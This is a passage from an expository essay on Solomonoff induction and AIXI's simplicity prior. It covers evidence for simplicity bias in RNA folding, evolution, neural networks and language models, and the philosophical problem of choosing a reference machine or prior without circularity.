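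After finitely many mistakes, Bob will have a program that predicts his results correctly. If he and Alice are far enough apart, her messages will then reach him faster than light. Physicists have good reason to think such messages are impossible, so Bendersky and colleagues conclude that no program with a known time limit produces the results. This poses a problem for the Speed Prior in particular, because that prior favours fast programs.

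The argument doesn't quite refute Schmidhuber. Bob can never be sure that he has found the right program, and finding it might take longer than the universe lasts. The argument also requires a schedule that the program can't predict, but a program that ran the whole universe would compute Alice and Bob's schedule too. Still, the hidden generator would have to use influences between distant particles that nobody has managed to exploit, and there is no good evidence that it exists.

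### Predictions that hold on every machine

Müller proved that his own method could not pick out a natural reference machine, and has since tried to do without one. In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), he defends a theory called Algorithmic Idealism against Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher who believes in a fundamental physical world. They call the paper an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree.

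In Müller's theory, a person at any moment is a pattern, which the simplest version represents as a finite string of bits. The universal prior gives the chance of each possible next bit. Müller treats the prior as a law of nature that determines what the person experiences next, rather than as a set of beliefs. Since the chances depend on the reference machine, the theory's predictions are only those statistical claims that hold for every universal machine.

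The most important prediction of Müller's theory is that people's experiences will probably come to look as if they lived in a simple external world with computable, probabilistic laws. For any such world W, the probability that experience converges to what W would produce is at least 2^(−K(W)), so this guaranteed minimum is higher for simpler worlds. We seem to live in such a world, which Müller counts as evidence for the theory. Quantum randomness is consistent with the prediction because the laws may involve chance.

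This evidence is weaker if we keep only what holds on every universal machine. Any particular computable world, however complicated it seems to us, has a short program on some universal machine. The theory therefore implies that every computable world has a positive probability, but not that laws ten pages long are more probable than some particular set of laws a thousand pages long. McQueen and Müller compare their practice to approximations in physics that work when some quantity is small, even though nobody defines "small" precisely. That may be good enough for natural machines, if we know which ones those are. People who believe in an external world and have a simplicity prior also expect compact laws, so observing such laws does not favour Müller's theory over their view.

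The two also debate Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of scattered matter, complete with false memories. In some cosmological models these vastly outnumber ordinary brains, which seems to imply that you are probably one and about to disintegrate. Müller answers that an ordinary next moment is much more compressible given your present state, and is therefore more likely however many Boltzmann brains there are. McQueen objects that a Boltzmann brain's state might already contain traces of its chaotic surroundings, which would make disintegration the predictable next step. Müller replies that in almost all such brains the state would be nearly uncorrelated with the surroundings. But he concedes that people have access to only part of their own state, and that the theory needs to explain how they should make predictions from that part.

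McQueen also asks what the chances in Müller's theory refer to. If a self moves from one pattern to another, you might be talking to a relative whose self has just moved elsewhere. If a self is only a series of patterns, nothing seems to connect one pattern to the next, because bit strings are not located in space or time. Müller points out that physicists use quantum theory successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. But he admits that physicists can repeat a quantum experiment many times and compare the results, whereas the private chances in his theory do not generally allow such a check.

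## Do simple rules win out in evolution and machine learning?

The laws of physics are a single example of simplicity. Biology and machine learning offer many more, because researchers can run a process repeatedly with random inputs and count the outcomes. If unrelated processes all produce simple results more often than complicated ones, AIXI's prior might describe a real tendency in the world. How much a study supports this depends on what it sampled, how it measured complexity, and whether the result concerns the world or only a learner.

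### Random inputs and simple outputs

An input–output map assigns an output to each possible input. RNA folding is an example. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and it folds as some units bond to others. The input is the order of the units, and the output is the pattern of bonds. Many chains fold into the same pattern, and some patterns come from more chains than others, so a random chain is more likely to produce those patterns.

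Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, argue that for many maps, the probability that a random input produces the output x is at most about

2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

where K̃(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. They call the resulting pattern simplicity bias. The formula sets only a ceiling, so complex outputs must be rare but simple ones need not be common. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) shows that outputs far below the ceiling come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are simple, so a random input seldom produces such an output.

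Since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, Dingle and colleagues use a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which is related to the method used in zip files. The measure counts the distinct patterns needed to build a string of bits, so a repetitive string gets a low score.

They tested the formula on several maps, including these:

| Map | Input | Output | Share of outputs that half the inputs produce | Are common outputs simple? |
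|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | A chain of 55 units | The pattern of bonds | Under 0.1% | Yes |
| Model of a daily body clock | 15 parameters | The rise and fall of one chemical | 2% | Yes |
| Model of traded prices | Random market noise | Whether the price is high or low at each of 40 steps | 0.6% | Yes |
| Rules for drawing plants | A growth rule of up to nine symbols | A branching shape | 3% | Yes |
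| Random matrix | 32 bits | 32 bits | Under 0.1% | No |

The argument for the ceiling uses the same method that turns any prior into a code. Anyone who has the map can run every input, count how often each output appears, and give the common outputs short codewords. If the map is also easy to describe, these outputs have short descriptions even when the description has to include the map. The method was uninformative when an agent could choose any code it liked, but it is informative here because the map must be simple.

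The random matrix fails that condition. It is a 32-by-32 grid of randomly chosen 1s and −1s. A computer multiplies the grid by the input and records whether each resulting number is negative. A few outputs are far more common than the rest, but they are no simpler. Their short codewords can be decoded only with the grid, which takes 1,024 bits to write down. Dingle and colleagues also built grids from a single row of 1s and −1s, shifting it one place for each new row. Simplicity bias appeared only when that first row was very simple.

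This is the most informative of their results because it shows where the bias comes from. Simple mechanisms with random inputs tend to produce simple outputs. But a defender of AIXI's prior needs evidence that simple mechanisms are themselves more likely than complicated ones, which this result doesn't provide.

The argument also requires many more inputs than outputs, a large number of outputs, a nonlinear map, and outputs that don't merely look random. Even with these conditions, *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) treats it as an open question which systems will show the bias.

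We also can't use the measurements to determine how fast an agent's weights should fall as complexity rises, because their bits of estimated complexity aren't comparable to AIXI's bits of program length. For RNA the constant a is 0.32, so ten more bits of estimated complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of about nine, whereas ten more bits of program length lower AIXI's weights by a factor of about a thousand. These chains have roughly 10^13 possible folding patterns, and the value of a implies that the most complex ones score about 135 bits, even though writing such a pattern out takes only 110. The estimate can rank patterns usefully, but it clearly isn't the length of their shortest programs.

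### What mutation offers to selection

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to living things. Mutations change genes at random, and growth is an input–output map from genes to bodies. Natural selection can act only on variants that have already appeared. A form that many different genomes produce will appear sooner and more often, even if it has no advantage.

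Their main simulation uses square tiles that stick together at matching edges. A genome describes up to 16 kinds of tile, and the fittest genomes build a shape of exactly 16 tiles. Every such shape is equally fit, so selection favours none of them. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 possible shapes look the same after a quarter turn, but those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations.

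Johnston and colleagues measured the complexity of a shape by the number of different edge types needed to build it. Symmetric shapes score low because they can use the same edge types in several places. When the researchers generated 100 million random genomes without selection, the 16-tile shapes appeared with nearly the same relative frequencies as in the evolved populations.

They found similar patterns in data from real organisms. Among 34,287 groups of proteins that bind together in cells, the most common arrangements of six proteins were highly symmetric and needed few kinds of binding surface. RNA chains of 30 units can fold into about three million patterns, but only 17,603 occur in a database of natural molecules. The frequencies of those patterns in nature had a correlation of 0.71 with their frequencies among random chains. For chains of 100 units, grouped by overall shape, the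 correlation was 0.92.

Researchers randomly varied 156 chemical parameters in a model of how yeast cells divide and recorded how the concentration of an important molecule rose and fell. The curve for natural yeast was both the simplest and the most common they found.

Unlike the tile simulation, the protein and RNA results are evidence about the world, but they have weaknesses. The RNA folds are software predictions, and the databases contain only molecules that biologists have studied. Johnston and colleagues got similar results from a second RNA database. They think the close numerical match between tiles and proteins is probably partly luck, and they expect little bias in traits that depend on many genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) reports simplicity bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, computer-drawn figures that loosely imitate how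 bodies develop, but says that clear evidence from real development will be harder to find.

All this depends on the simplicity of chemistry. The rules for bonding are the same for a chain of 30 units as for a chain of 100, so the map from chains to folds has a short description. Someone who already accepts that physical laws are compact should expect much of what Johnston and colleagues found. Their work still adds something, because compact laws could have produced results that only looked random. An agent could not easily have learned from such a world, even if a short program generated it.

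### Neural networks

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units to produce an answer, and training adjusts its parameters until the answers fit a set of examples. Many successful networks have far more parameters than examples, so we might expect them to overfit.

Chris Mingard and colleagues argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) that a bias towards simple functions explains much of why this doesn't happen. They studied networks that give a yes-or-no answer to each of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs, which allows 2^128 possible functions. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. The frequencies of these functions are in effect the network's prior. Like the learning coefficient, this prior depends on how many parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

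Mingard and colleagues estimated a function's complexity, K̃, by applying a Lempel–Ziv measure to its list of 128 answers. In their standard network, the probability of a function fell with its complexity, roughly as 2^(−K̃).

That rate matters because there are so many complex functions. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total. If the probabilities fell a little more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K), the functions with a complexity of 100 bits would together be about a thousand times more likely than those with a complexity of 50 bits. A network with this prior would usually find a complicated way to fit its examples, even though each simple function was more likely than each complicated one.

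To test whether the bias affects learning, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network usually computed one of those. They then trained the original network and the one with the weaker bias on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. The original network made far fewer mistakes when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

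Networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits and photographs of objects showed a similar pattern. A wider range of starting parameters made complex functions more probable before training and led to more mistakes. The experimenters measured complexity differently here, by estimating how often a small change to an image changed the network's answer. For the digits, the advantage of a stronger bias towards simple functions shrank when they made the task more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the labels.

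These experiments are good evidence that simplicity bias helps networks learn simple functions. They also give a practical reason for a function's prior weight to fall with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grows, although the exact rate depends on how complexity is measured. Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger than it is in the standard network, and they note that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to learn.

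They go further and suggest that networks succeed in science because their biases "recapitulate something deep about the structure of the natural world". Part of the match between networks and the problems they solve comes from selection. Engineers have spent decades keeping the designs and starting parameters that worked and discarding the rest. They also work on problems they have some hope of solving. People invented written digits to be easy to tell apart, so a learner's success with them is weak evidence about nature. We might still learn something from the match about proteins or the weather, where nobody designed the data, but even there researchers mostly publish results on problems where their networks succeed.

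A simple function can also fit the data for the wrong reason. A network might learn to recognise camels by looking for sand, then fail when it sees a camel in a zoo. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) therefore recommends avoiding very simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades. It argues that if an easy solution existed, someone would probably have found it. This policy is reasonable for someone who knows that history, and it doesn't conflict with a simplicity prior for an agent that knows nothing. But it does show that machine learning sometimes succeeds by avoiding simple solutions.

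### Language models as universal predictors

The most ambitious claim is that training a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text approximates Solomonoff's prior. Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove this in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*.

Wan and Mei build on 2024 work by Delétang and colleagues on language models as compressors. A suitable code can store a text in about as many bits as the model's log loss on it, so better predictions mean shorter files. Wan and Mei describe a program that reconstructs a text by using the model to decode its compressed file. Training shortens the file and therefore the program, so they interpret training as a search for the shortest program that produces the text.

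But the program also needs the model. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits. Wan and Mei leave this out of the program's length by building the trained model into the reference machine. Any other predictor, even a very bad one, could become ideal in the same way. Their machine resembles the one with a favourite record of coin tosses wired into it, except that the wired-in part contains much of what people have written.

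Even on that machine, the approximation isn't close. By dominance, Solomonoff's prior always gives a text at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the language model gives it, but Wan and Mei's version adds about two bits to the compressed file for every token. By their formula, it gives a text of 1,000 tokens less than 1/2^2000 of the model's probability, and the gap grows with the length of the text. They remove this penalty by rescaling the next-token probabilities, but the result is just the language model's own prediction. The proof doesn't show that this prediction is close to Solomonoff's.

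Their experiment tests a different idea. They put ten worked examples into a model's prompt, using either those on which the model had been least confident or those on which it had been most confident. The least-confident examples gave better results in all twelve combinations of four models and three tasks. The largest gain was in detecting spam, where one small model's accuracy rose from 77% to 90%. The largest model gained 0.3 percentage points on the same task. The method may be useful, but difficult examples could be more informative for many reasons unrelated to Solomonoff.

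Grau-Moya and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2024, training several kinds of network on the output of random programs run on a universal machine. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, report that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, often did best on sequences no longer than those in training but often did worst on longer ones. Young and Witbrock suggest that one design choice may explain this. The transformers identified each place in a sequence by a fixed label, and they had never seen the labels for places beyond the 256th.

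Young and Witbrock propose the hypothesis that transformers approximate Solomonoff's method, and collect evidence for and against it. In its favour, networks can in principle imitate any program, and one older kind needs only 1,058 artificial neurons to imitate a universal machine. Against it, trained transformers cope well with patterns that need only a fixed amount of memory, but less well with patterns that need more. Young and Witbrock therefore also consider that a transformer may be more like a mixture of simple machines with limited memory. If so, its success would support a prior over a much smaller class of environments than AIXI's.

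Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea for practical use in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*. They asked a language model for six possible explanations of a puzzle with small coloured grids, then scored each explanation by its accuracy and its length in tokens. The shortest explanation gets a simplicity score of 1, the longest gets 0, and the rest are scored in proportion between them, so lengths of 40, 50 and 60 tokens give scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The longest explanation therefore has no influence on the prediction, even if it is the only one that fits every example. Solomonoff's prior never rules out an explanation for being long, and Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not universal.

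### Do these results support AIXI's prior?

These findings give an advocate of the simplicity prior a reasonable case. RNA, proteins, model body clocks and neural networks have little in common physically, and nobody designed the natural ones to imitate a universal machine reading coin tosses. Yet in each case, simple outcomes appear much more often than they would if all outcomes were equally likely. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) also lists finite-state machines and other dynamical systems as examples. An agent that expected simple outcomes would have a head start in predicting any of these systems. The findings are strong evidence against a prior that treats every sequence as equally likely, and make the preference for simplicity look less like a quirk of human taste.

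But these examples are less independent than they seem. Dingle and colleagues argue that they all arise because the mechanisms are simple and the inputs are close to random. AIXI's prior, however, is about which mechanisms to expect. To extend the argument to whole worlds, we would have to suppose that some simple process produced the laws of nature from random inputs. That is Solomonoff's coin-toss picture again, and experiments on RNA don't test it.

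In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg agrees that the bias Mingard and colleagues found is interesting and may be important. But he objects to treating it as a stand-in for "the" universal simplicity prior, since every predictor favours what is simple under some method of compression. He also doubts that the uncomputable ideal offers engineers useful advice. Telling them to approximate it amounts to telling them to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He thinks they would do better to ask which data a network's assumptions do and don't suit.

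This seems right as an objection to using Solomonoff's theory to explain why networks work. The experiments are still relevant to the prior, because evidence that simple patterns are common is useful whether or not the theory helps engineers. We still need to ask which notion of simplicity the evidence supports.

Lempel–Ziv compression, a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, finds repetition, but it can't shorten a long run of binary digits of π, which a short program can print. Dingle and colleagues have to exclude maps that produce many outputs of this kind, because their estimate would wrongly score those outputs as complex. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, likewise expect that networks won't predict the output of a good pseudorandom number generator. AIXI's prior gives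 such sequences a high starting weight if the generator's program and starting value are short. The experiments therefore support a preference for visible regularity, which a computable prior could also have, but they provide no evidence for the extra weight that AIXI's prior gives to hidden patterns.

A different outcome could have counted against the prior. If natural RNA had behaved like the random matrix, some folds would have been very common without being simple. If the networks with the weaker bias had done better on photographs and other ordinary data, that would have suggested such data are not simple in the relevant sense. The clearest counterexample would be a natural process that produces the same incompressible pattern of a million bits half the time. By the argument for the ceiling, any description of that process would be about a million bits long. Finding many such processes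 would be good evidence that our world is not one of the simple worlds AIXI's prior favours.

Nobody has reported anything like that, which modestly supports the claim that simple worlds are more likely. The same results fit Schmidhuber's Speed Prior at least as well as AIXI's prior, because RNA folding and small neural networks are quick to simulate. They also aren't evidence for or against the claim that rationality requires AIXI's prior. An agent with that prior would do badly for a long time in a world full of incompressible mechanisms, but an advocate could still say that the prior was the rational one to start with.

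## Can any test choose between priors without assuming one?

Evidence from physics, biology and machine learning counts against some priors, but it supports AIXI's prior only about as well as it supports several rivals. An obvious way to choose among them is to give each prior the same record of observations, add up the log loss of its predictions, and prefer the prior with the lowest total.

Suppose prior A loses 420 bits on a 1,000-bit record and prior B loses 450. A assigned the record a probability of 2^(−420) and B assigned it 2^(−450), so by Bayes' rule the record shifts the odds in A's favour by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion. But the final odds also depend on the starting odds. If we initially considered A 2^40 times less credible than B, then B is still 2^10, or about a thousand, times more credible than A. Anyone who picks the prior with the lower loss has in effect given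 the two equal starting odds.

Starting weights matter little when the list of candidate priors is short. If a million priors start with equal weights and one beats each of the others by 40 bits, it ends up with more than 99.999% of the weight. But it is impossible to give equal weights to an infinite list of priors, for the same reason it is impossible with an infinite list of environments.

Program lengths could supply the starting odds instead. Suppose A and B both come from universal machines, and specifying A takes 40 bits on B's machine, while specifying B takes only 5 bits on A's. If we measure on B's machine, A starts at odds of 2^(−40) and B finishes ahead by a factor of 2^10. If we measure on A's machine, B starts at odds of 2^(−5) and A finishes ahead by a factor of 2^35. The record favours A by the same factor of 2^30 in both calculations, but the prior that finishes ahead is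 the one whose machine we used to measure program length.

More data may not decide between A and B. B's prior is a mixture that includes A with a weight of about 2^(−40), so by dominance B never falls more than about 40 bits behind A, however long the record gets. Similarly, A never falls more than about 5 bits behind B. Someone who starts with odds of 2^50 to one against A will therefore still prefer B after infinitely many observations.

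Nobody could compute the exact scores of two universal priors, because more searching might always find another program that prints the record, and each one lowers the loss. The figures of 420 and 450 could therefore only be upper limits, and further searching might reverse their order.

### A machine built after the event

The contest has a worse problem if people can enter a prior after seeing the record. Suppose B's reference machine is an ordinary universal machine U, and someone builds the record into a new machine, R. Like the earlier machine V, R runs programs for U after an initial 0, but after an initial 1 it prints the record followed by endless zeros. The prior based on R therefore loses at most one bit on the record and beats A by about 419 bits.

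R's agent is now almost certain that the next observations will all be zeros. When the first 1 appears, the agent loses about 450 bits at once, the same amount it had seemed to save, and from then on it predicts exactly as U's agent does. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) gives another example, a machine on which "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing next door" is a very short program.

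We could penalise R for having the record built in by adding the length of each machine's description to its loss, but we would have to choose a machine on which to measure that length. Describing R on U takes about 450 bits because the description must include the record, while describing U on R takes one bit, a 0.

| Machine used to measure | U: description + loss | R: description + loss | Lower total |
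|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 + 450 = 450 | about 450 + 1 = 451 | About level |
| R | 1 + 450 = 451 | 0 + 1 = 1 | R, by 450 bits |

The penalty removes R's whole advantage if we measure it on U, but makes almost no difference if we measure it on R. We can't conclude from the lengths alone that R is the rigged machine rather than U.

Disqualifying R because someone built it after the event would conflict with Hutter's answer to the problem of old evidence, which was that it doesn't matter when anyone thought of a theory. A better reason is that a person who copies a record will match it whatever it contains, so the match is no sign of insight. This would persuade me, and most people, if we knew how R was made, but it relies on beliefs about how people build machines, which an agent with no experience doesn't have.

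Building data into a machine isn't always cheating. Young points out that when an ideal learner updates a hyperprior on a set of sequences, the result is equivalent to the prior of some other universal machine. Honest learning therefore also produces a machine adapted to the data. Unlike R's builder, though, the honest learner has already made its mistakes, which would have counted in the contest.

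### Scoring only new data

Forecasting competitions prevent this kind of copying by collecting entries before the outcomes are known. We could do the same with priors. A person who had to guess 1,000 random bits in advance would have a 1 in 2^1000 chance of building R.

This rule is sensible, but it changes what the contest measures. Suppose A loses 205 bits on the first half of the record and 215 on the second, while B loses 200 and 250. B wins the first half by 5 bits and A wins the second by 35, so the winner depends on which half is scored. By the second half, both agents have also learned from the first, so a contest that starts there compares their posteriors, whereas an ultimate prior is supposed to be the right one before any observations.

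It also makes the scores harder to compute. The loss on the second half is the total loss minus the loss on the first half, and further searching could lower either figure. An estimate of the difference may therefore be too high or too low, so we no longer have even an upper limit on the score.

The main difficulty, which comes from Goodman, is that two priors can agree on everything so far and disagree about tomorrow. In Matolcsi's example, the laws of nature make the sun rise every day until June 1, 2026, and never again. The sun has kept rising since that date, which refutes this hypothesis but not the versions with later dates, such as one in 2027. Two priors that differ only over one of those later dates would still have equal scores, even if they were chosen in advance. Sterkenburg writes in *Universal Prediction* that a prior settles "by stipulation" Goodman's question of which patterns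 to extrapolate. We also extrapolate a pattern when we expect the prior with the best score so far to keep doing well.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers whether evolution could serve as such a test, since animals with bad expectations tended to die. He accepts that our genes may give us useful information before we observe anything. But he argues that we can trust this inherited prior only to the extent that evolution resembles Bayesian updating, which would itself have needed a prior. Inherited expectations are a good starting point for a person, but they already reflect our ancestors' experience.

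### Conclusions that hold on many machines

We could avoid choosing a single machine by relying only on conclusions that hold for every reasonable machine. Suppose we accept any machine whose compilers to and from U are each at most 100 bits long. If environment X is 250 bits simpler than environment Y on U, then X is simpler on every machine we accept. Changing machines changes each environment's complexity by at most 100 bits, so the difference shrinks by at most 200.

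This is useful for deciding which theories the data have ruled out, but it doesn't help with prediction. The accepted machines include gruesome ones like G, which invert U's output after a certain position, because a hundred bits should be enough to describe the inversion. Y is ruled out whichever accepted machine we use, but the prediction of what happens next depends on which one we choose.

We also chose U as the centre of the family. R isn't in it, because the compiler for R on U exceeds the length limit. A family centred on R with the same limit would exclude U.

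Carnap's inductive logic shows what a better-behaved family looks like. For a coin, his methods give the next toss a probability of heads of

(heads + λ/2) / (tosses + λ)

where λ determines how slowly the method responds to the data. With λ = 2 this is Laplace's rule. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, λ = 2 gives a probability of 0.700 and λ = 100 gives 0.682. After 700,000 heads in a million tosses, both give 0.700 to three decimal places. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that if reasonable people's values of λ differed only in ways that experience would swamp, Carnap's failure to find a single correct method would be too mild to call a failure.

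These methods come to agree because they share the strong assumption that the order of the tosses doesn't matter. Universal priors share only the assumption that a program can express the environment. Sterkenburg proves that, for some sequences, the predictions of two universal priors never converge, even though their total losses always stay within a constant of each other. To get a family whose predictions converge as Carnap's do, we would have to assume much more about the world, which AIXI's advocates want to avoid.

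### Following the methods with the best record

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz's theory of meta-induction is the most successful attempt to do without such assumptions. It develops Reichenbach's idea that we might justify induction by showing that it succeeds if any method does. Schurz's forecaster watches other forecasters and gives more weight to those who have predicted well. Sterkenburg notes that the theory's central results come from the mathematics of prediction with expert advice.

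Suppose there are 1,024 forecasters, including scientists, gamblers and a crystal-gazer. We give each an initial weight of 1/1024 and update the weights by Bayes' rule after every observation. By the same argument as for dominance, our total log loss is never more than 10 bits above the best forecaster's. This holds for every sequence, even one that no program can produce. If the crystal-gazer turns out to be right, our predictions will soon be almost the same as the crystal-gazer's.

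We also don't have to believe that any forecaster has a true theory. Suppose every forecaster treats the weather as independent tosses of a biased coin, when rain actually makes more rain likely. All of them are wrong, but one may still have the right long-run frequency, and we will do nearly as well as that one. For some other ways of scoring predictions, a similar guarantee needs a different rule for updating the weights.

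Schurz then argues that a meta-inductivist should now follow methods that expect the future to resemble the past, because they have done better so far than their rivals. I think this is a good answer to someone who asks why we should trust science rather than a crystal-gazer. The first step of the argument is a theorem that doesn't assume nature is regular.

The theory justifies learning from success, but it doesn't determine which prior to adopt. The limit of 10 bits comes from giving 1,024 forecasters equal weights. With an infinite list, the limit for a forecaster of weight w is −log₂ w bits, so we have to decide which forecasters get large weights. The universal mixture is already a meta-inductive method that follows every predictor in Levin's class. The mixtures based on A, B and R are also meta-inductive, and each has its own guarantee.

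It also assumes that we can see how well every forecaster did. An agent that acts may never find out what would have happened if it had followed different advice, which is why AIXI kept obeying the dogmatic prior.

### Priors that recommend themselves

We could also ask each prior's user which prior they expect to do best. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis compares this to consulting consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. You would need to know which magazine to trust before you could use their rankings to choose one.

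Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. He argues that we should adopt only immodest methods. *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* explains that if you trusted a modest method, you should begin by replacing it, because by its own estimate some rival is more accurate. This test seems to need no outside standard, and at first it gave a remarkable result. With a measure of accuracy taken from Carnap, exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any given evidence.

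The immodest method is sometimes the one with λ = 0, which predicts that the future will exactly match the frequencies so far. After one toss that lands heads, it gives heads probability 1 on the next toss. Lewis thought that nobody could reasonably adopt this method and suggested reconsidering the assumptions, including the measure of accuracy. Stephen Spielman proposed ignoring a method's accuracy in circumstances that the evidence has ruled out. He proved that all of Carnap's methods are then immodest on any evidence, so the test no longer chooses between them.

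Log loss has the same effect. Suppose one agent thinks a coin has an 80% chance of heads and another thinks it is fair. The first expects to lose 0.72 bits per toss and expects the second to lose 1. The second expects to lose 1 bit per toss and expects the first to lose 1.32. Each expects to lose less with its own probabilities, and this holds for any two different sets of probabilities. An agent with R's prior would therefore also expect that prior to do better than any other.

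Other measures of accuracy can make an agent modest. Suppose the penalty is the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. An agent that believes heads has an 80% chance expects an average penalty of 0.32 if it announces 80%, but only 0.20 if it announces 100%. It should therefore announce something it doesn't believe. Most people would see this as a fault in the measure rather than in the belief. Self-recommendation is a reasonable minimum requirement, but every prior meets it under a suitable measure, and other measures exclude priors for bad reasons.

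### Accepting the circle

David Hume argued that we cannot justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic doesn't guarantee it, and if we point out that the expectation has worked so far, we assume what we wanted to prove. A commenter on *New Philosophical Work on Solomonoff Induction* makes the same objection to AIXI's kind of prior. To defend it by its success, we would have to trust our memories of that success, which already requires induction.

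Some philosophers accept this circularity. They point out that we can't defend the basic rules of logic without using logic either, and few people give up logic for that reason. Circular support can also be informative. Archaeologists check radiocarbon dates against historical records, and vice versa. Neither method has a foundation independent of all others, but their agreement still counts as evidence because they could have disagreed.

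But bad rules can support themselves too. Someone who expects whatever has happened most often to stop happening will have been wrong almost every day. By their own rule, a method that has failed so often will probably succeed tomorrow, so they keep using it. We can explain why this is foolish only by assuming a rule they reject.

A partial defence is that an agent only has to give some regular environment a positive weight, not believe in regularity from the start. If it gives a fair coin half its weight and an endless run of zeros only 2^(−100), then after 120 zeros it considers the endless run about two million times more probable than the coin. The justification is therefore less circular than it looks, because a very small initial weight on a pattern can be enough. How small that weight can be depends on how long the agent can wait, and the prior still determines which patterns receive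 it.

We might tell good circular justifications from bad ones by checking whether a prior could have failed its own test. An agent that is sure of an 80% chance of heads expects to lose about 722 bits on 1,000 tosses. If half the tosses land tails, it loses about 1,322 bits and has reason to doubt itself. But an agent that is certain the coin is fair expects to lose exactly 1,000 bits and always does, even if every toss lands heads, so its losses never give it reason to doubt itself, although it never learns.

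AIXI's prior is also hard to discredit by testing its predictions, though for a better reason. If the record is regular, a short program predicts it. If the record is random, the agent does nearly as well as someone who knew it was random, as with the quantum coin tosses. This adaptability is useful in a predictor, but it also means that the agent's success on a wide range of records would be little evidence that its starting weights were right.

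### Is there anything to justify?

All of these proposals are attempts to answer a question that many Bayesians reject. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who founded the subjectivist view of probability, held that rationality requires your probabilities to be consistent with one another. The usual version of the view also requires you to update them by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't specify which probabilities to start with. The philosopher Colin Howson compares the theory to logic, which shows what follows from your premises but not which premises to accept. He doesn't count even the updating rule among the theory's core principles.

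On this view, a prior expresses assumptions about the world, and no assumptions suit every world. Sterkenburg calls this the "Bayesian establishment view", though he notes that it has critics. The view removes the regress because it doesn't require a test to identify the best prior. AIXI's prior and R's prior are then both permissible starting points.

Carnap and Solomonoff both looked hard for objective methods, and both later accepted that some choice remains. Carnap came to allow that two reasonable people might use different methods, and that one person might use different methods at different times. Solomonoff recalled in 2009 that he had long considered the dependence on a reference machine "a serious flaw in the concept" and had tried to find an objective machine. He eventually accepted the choice of machine as an unavoidable way of putting prior information into the method.

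Matolcsi finds subjectivism appealing but cannot fully accept it. He doesn't want to treat someone's claim that there is a 50% chance of Bigfoot being in the next room as a matter of taste. The subjectivist can reply that most people's priors, combined with everything they have seen, make Bigfoot extremely unlikely. Suppose the believer gave each room an independent 50% chance and has looked into 1,000 rooms without finding Bigfoot. The believer has lost 1,000 bits, while someone who never expected Bigfoot has lost almost none.

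That settles the argument for most of us. But the believer thinks each room is independent of the others, which would make those 1,000 failures no evidence about the next room. The subjectivist can call this prior strange and refuse to act on it, but can't show that the believer has reasoned badly. In 2001, Max Albert complained more generally that a Bayesian could have reached any conclusion by starting from some suitable prior. This seems a serious drawback, but avoiding it would require a rule that excludes the believer's prior without assuming our own.

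### A prior as a measure of caring

Dai asks what the weights in a prior are supposed to measure and considers four answers. The weights could be beliefs about which possible world is real, or, if all possible worlds are real, beliefs about which one you are in. They could measure how real each world is. Or they could measure how much you care about each world, if all possible worlds are real.

Each answer faces the same objection. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but anyone who looks at AIXI's prior can work out which reference machine it uses. Dai asks where that information came from. He leans towards the fourth answer because people are allowed to have arbitrary values but not arbitrary beliefs. He admits that this may only add to the hard problems about values. A later post, *what does probability really mean*, says that many people seem to prefer interpreting probability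 as caring, but it expresses reservations.

Choices alone can't show whether an agent thinks a world is more likely or cares more about what happens there. To evaluate an action, an agent multiplies the weight of each world by the value of the result there, then adds up the products. Suppose Ada gives a simple world a weight of 0.9 and a complex world 0.1, and she values a prize equally in both. Ben gives each world a weight of 0.5, but he values a prize at 1.8 in the simple world and only 0.2 in the complex one.

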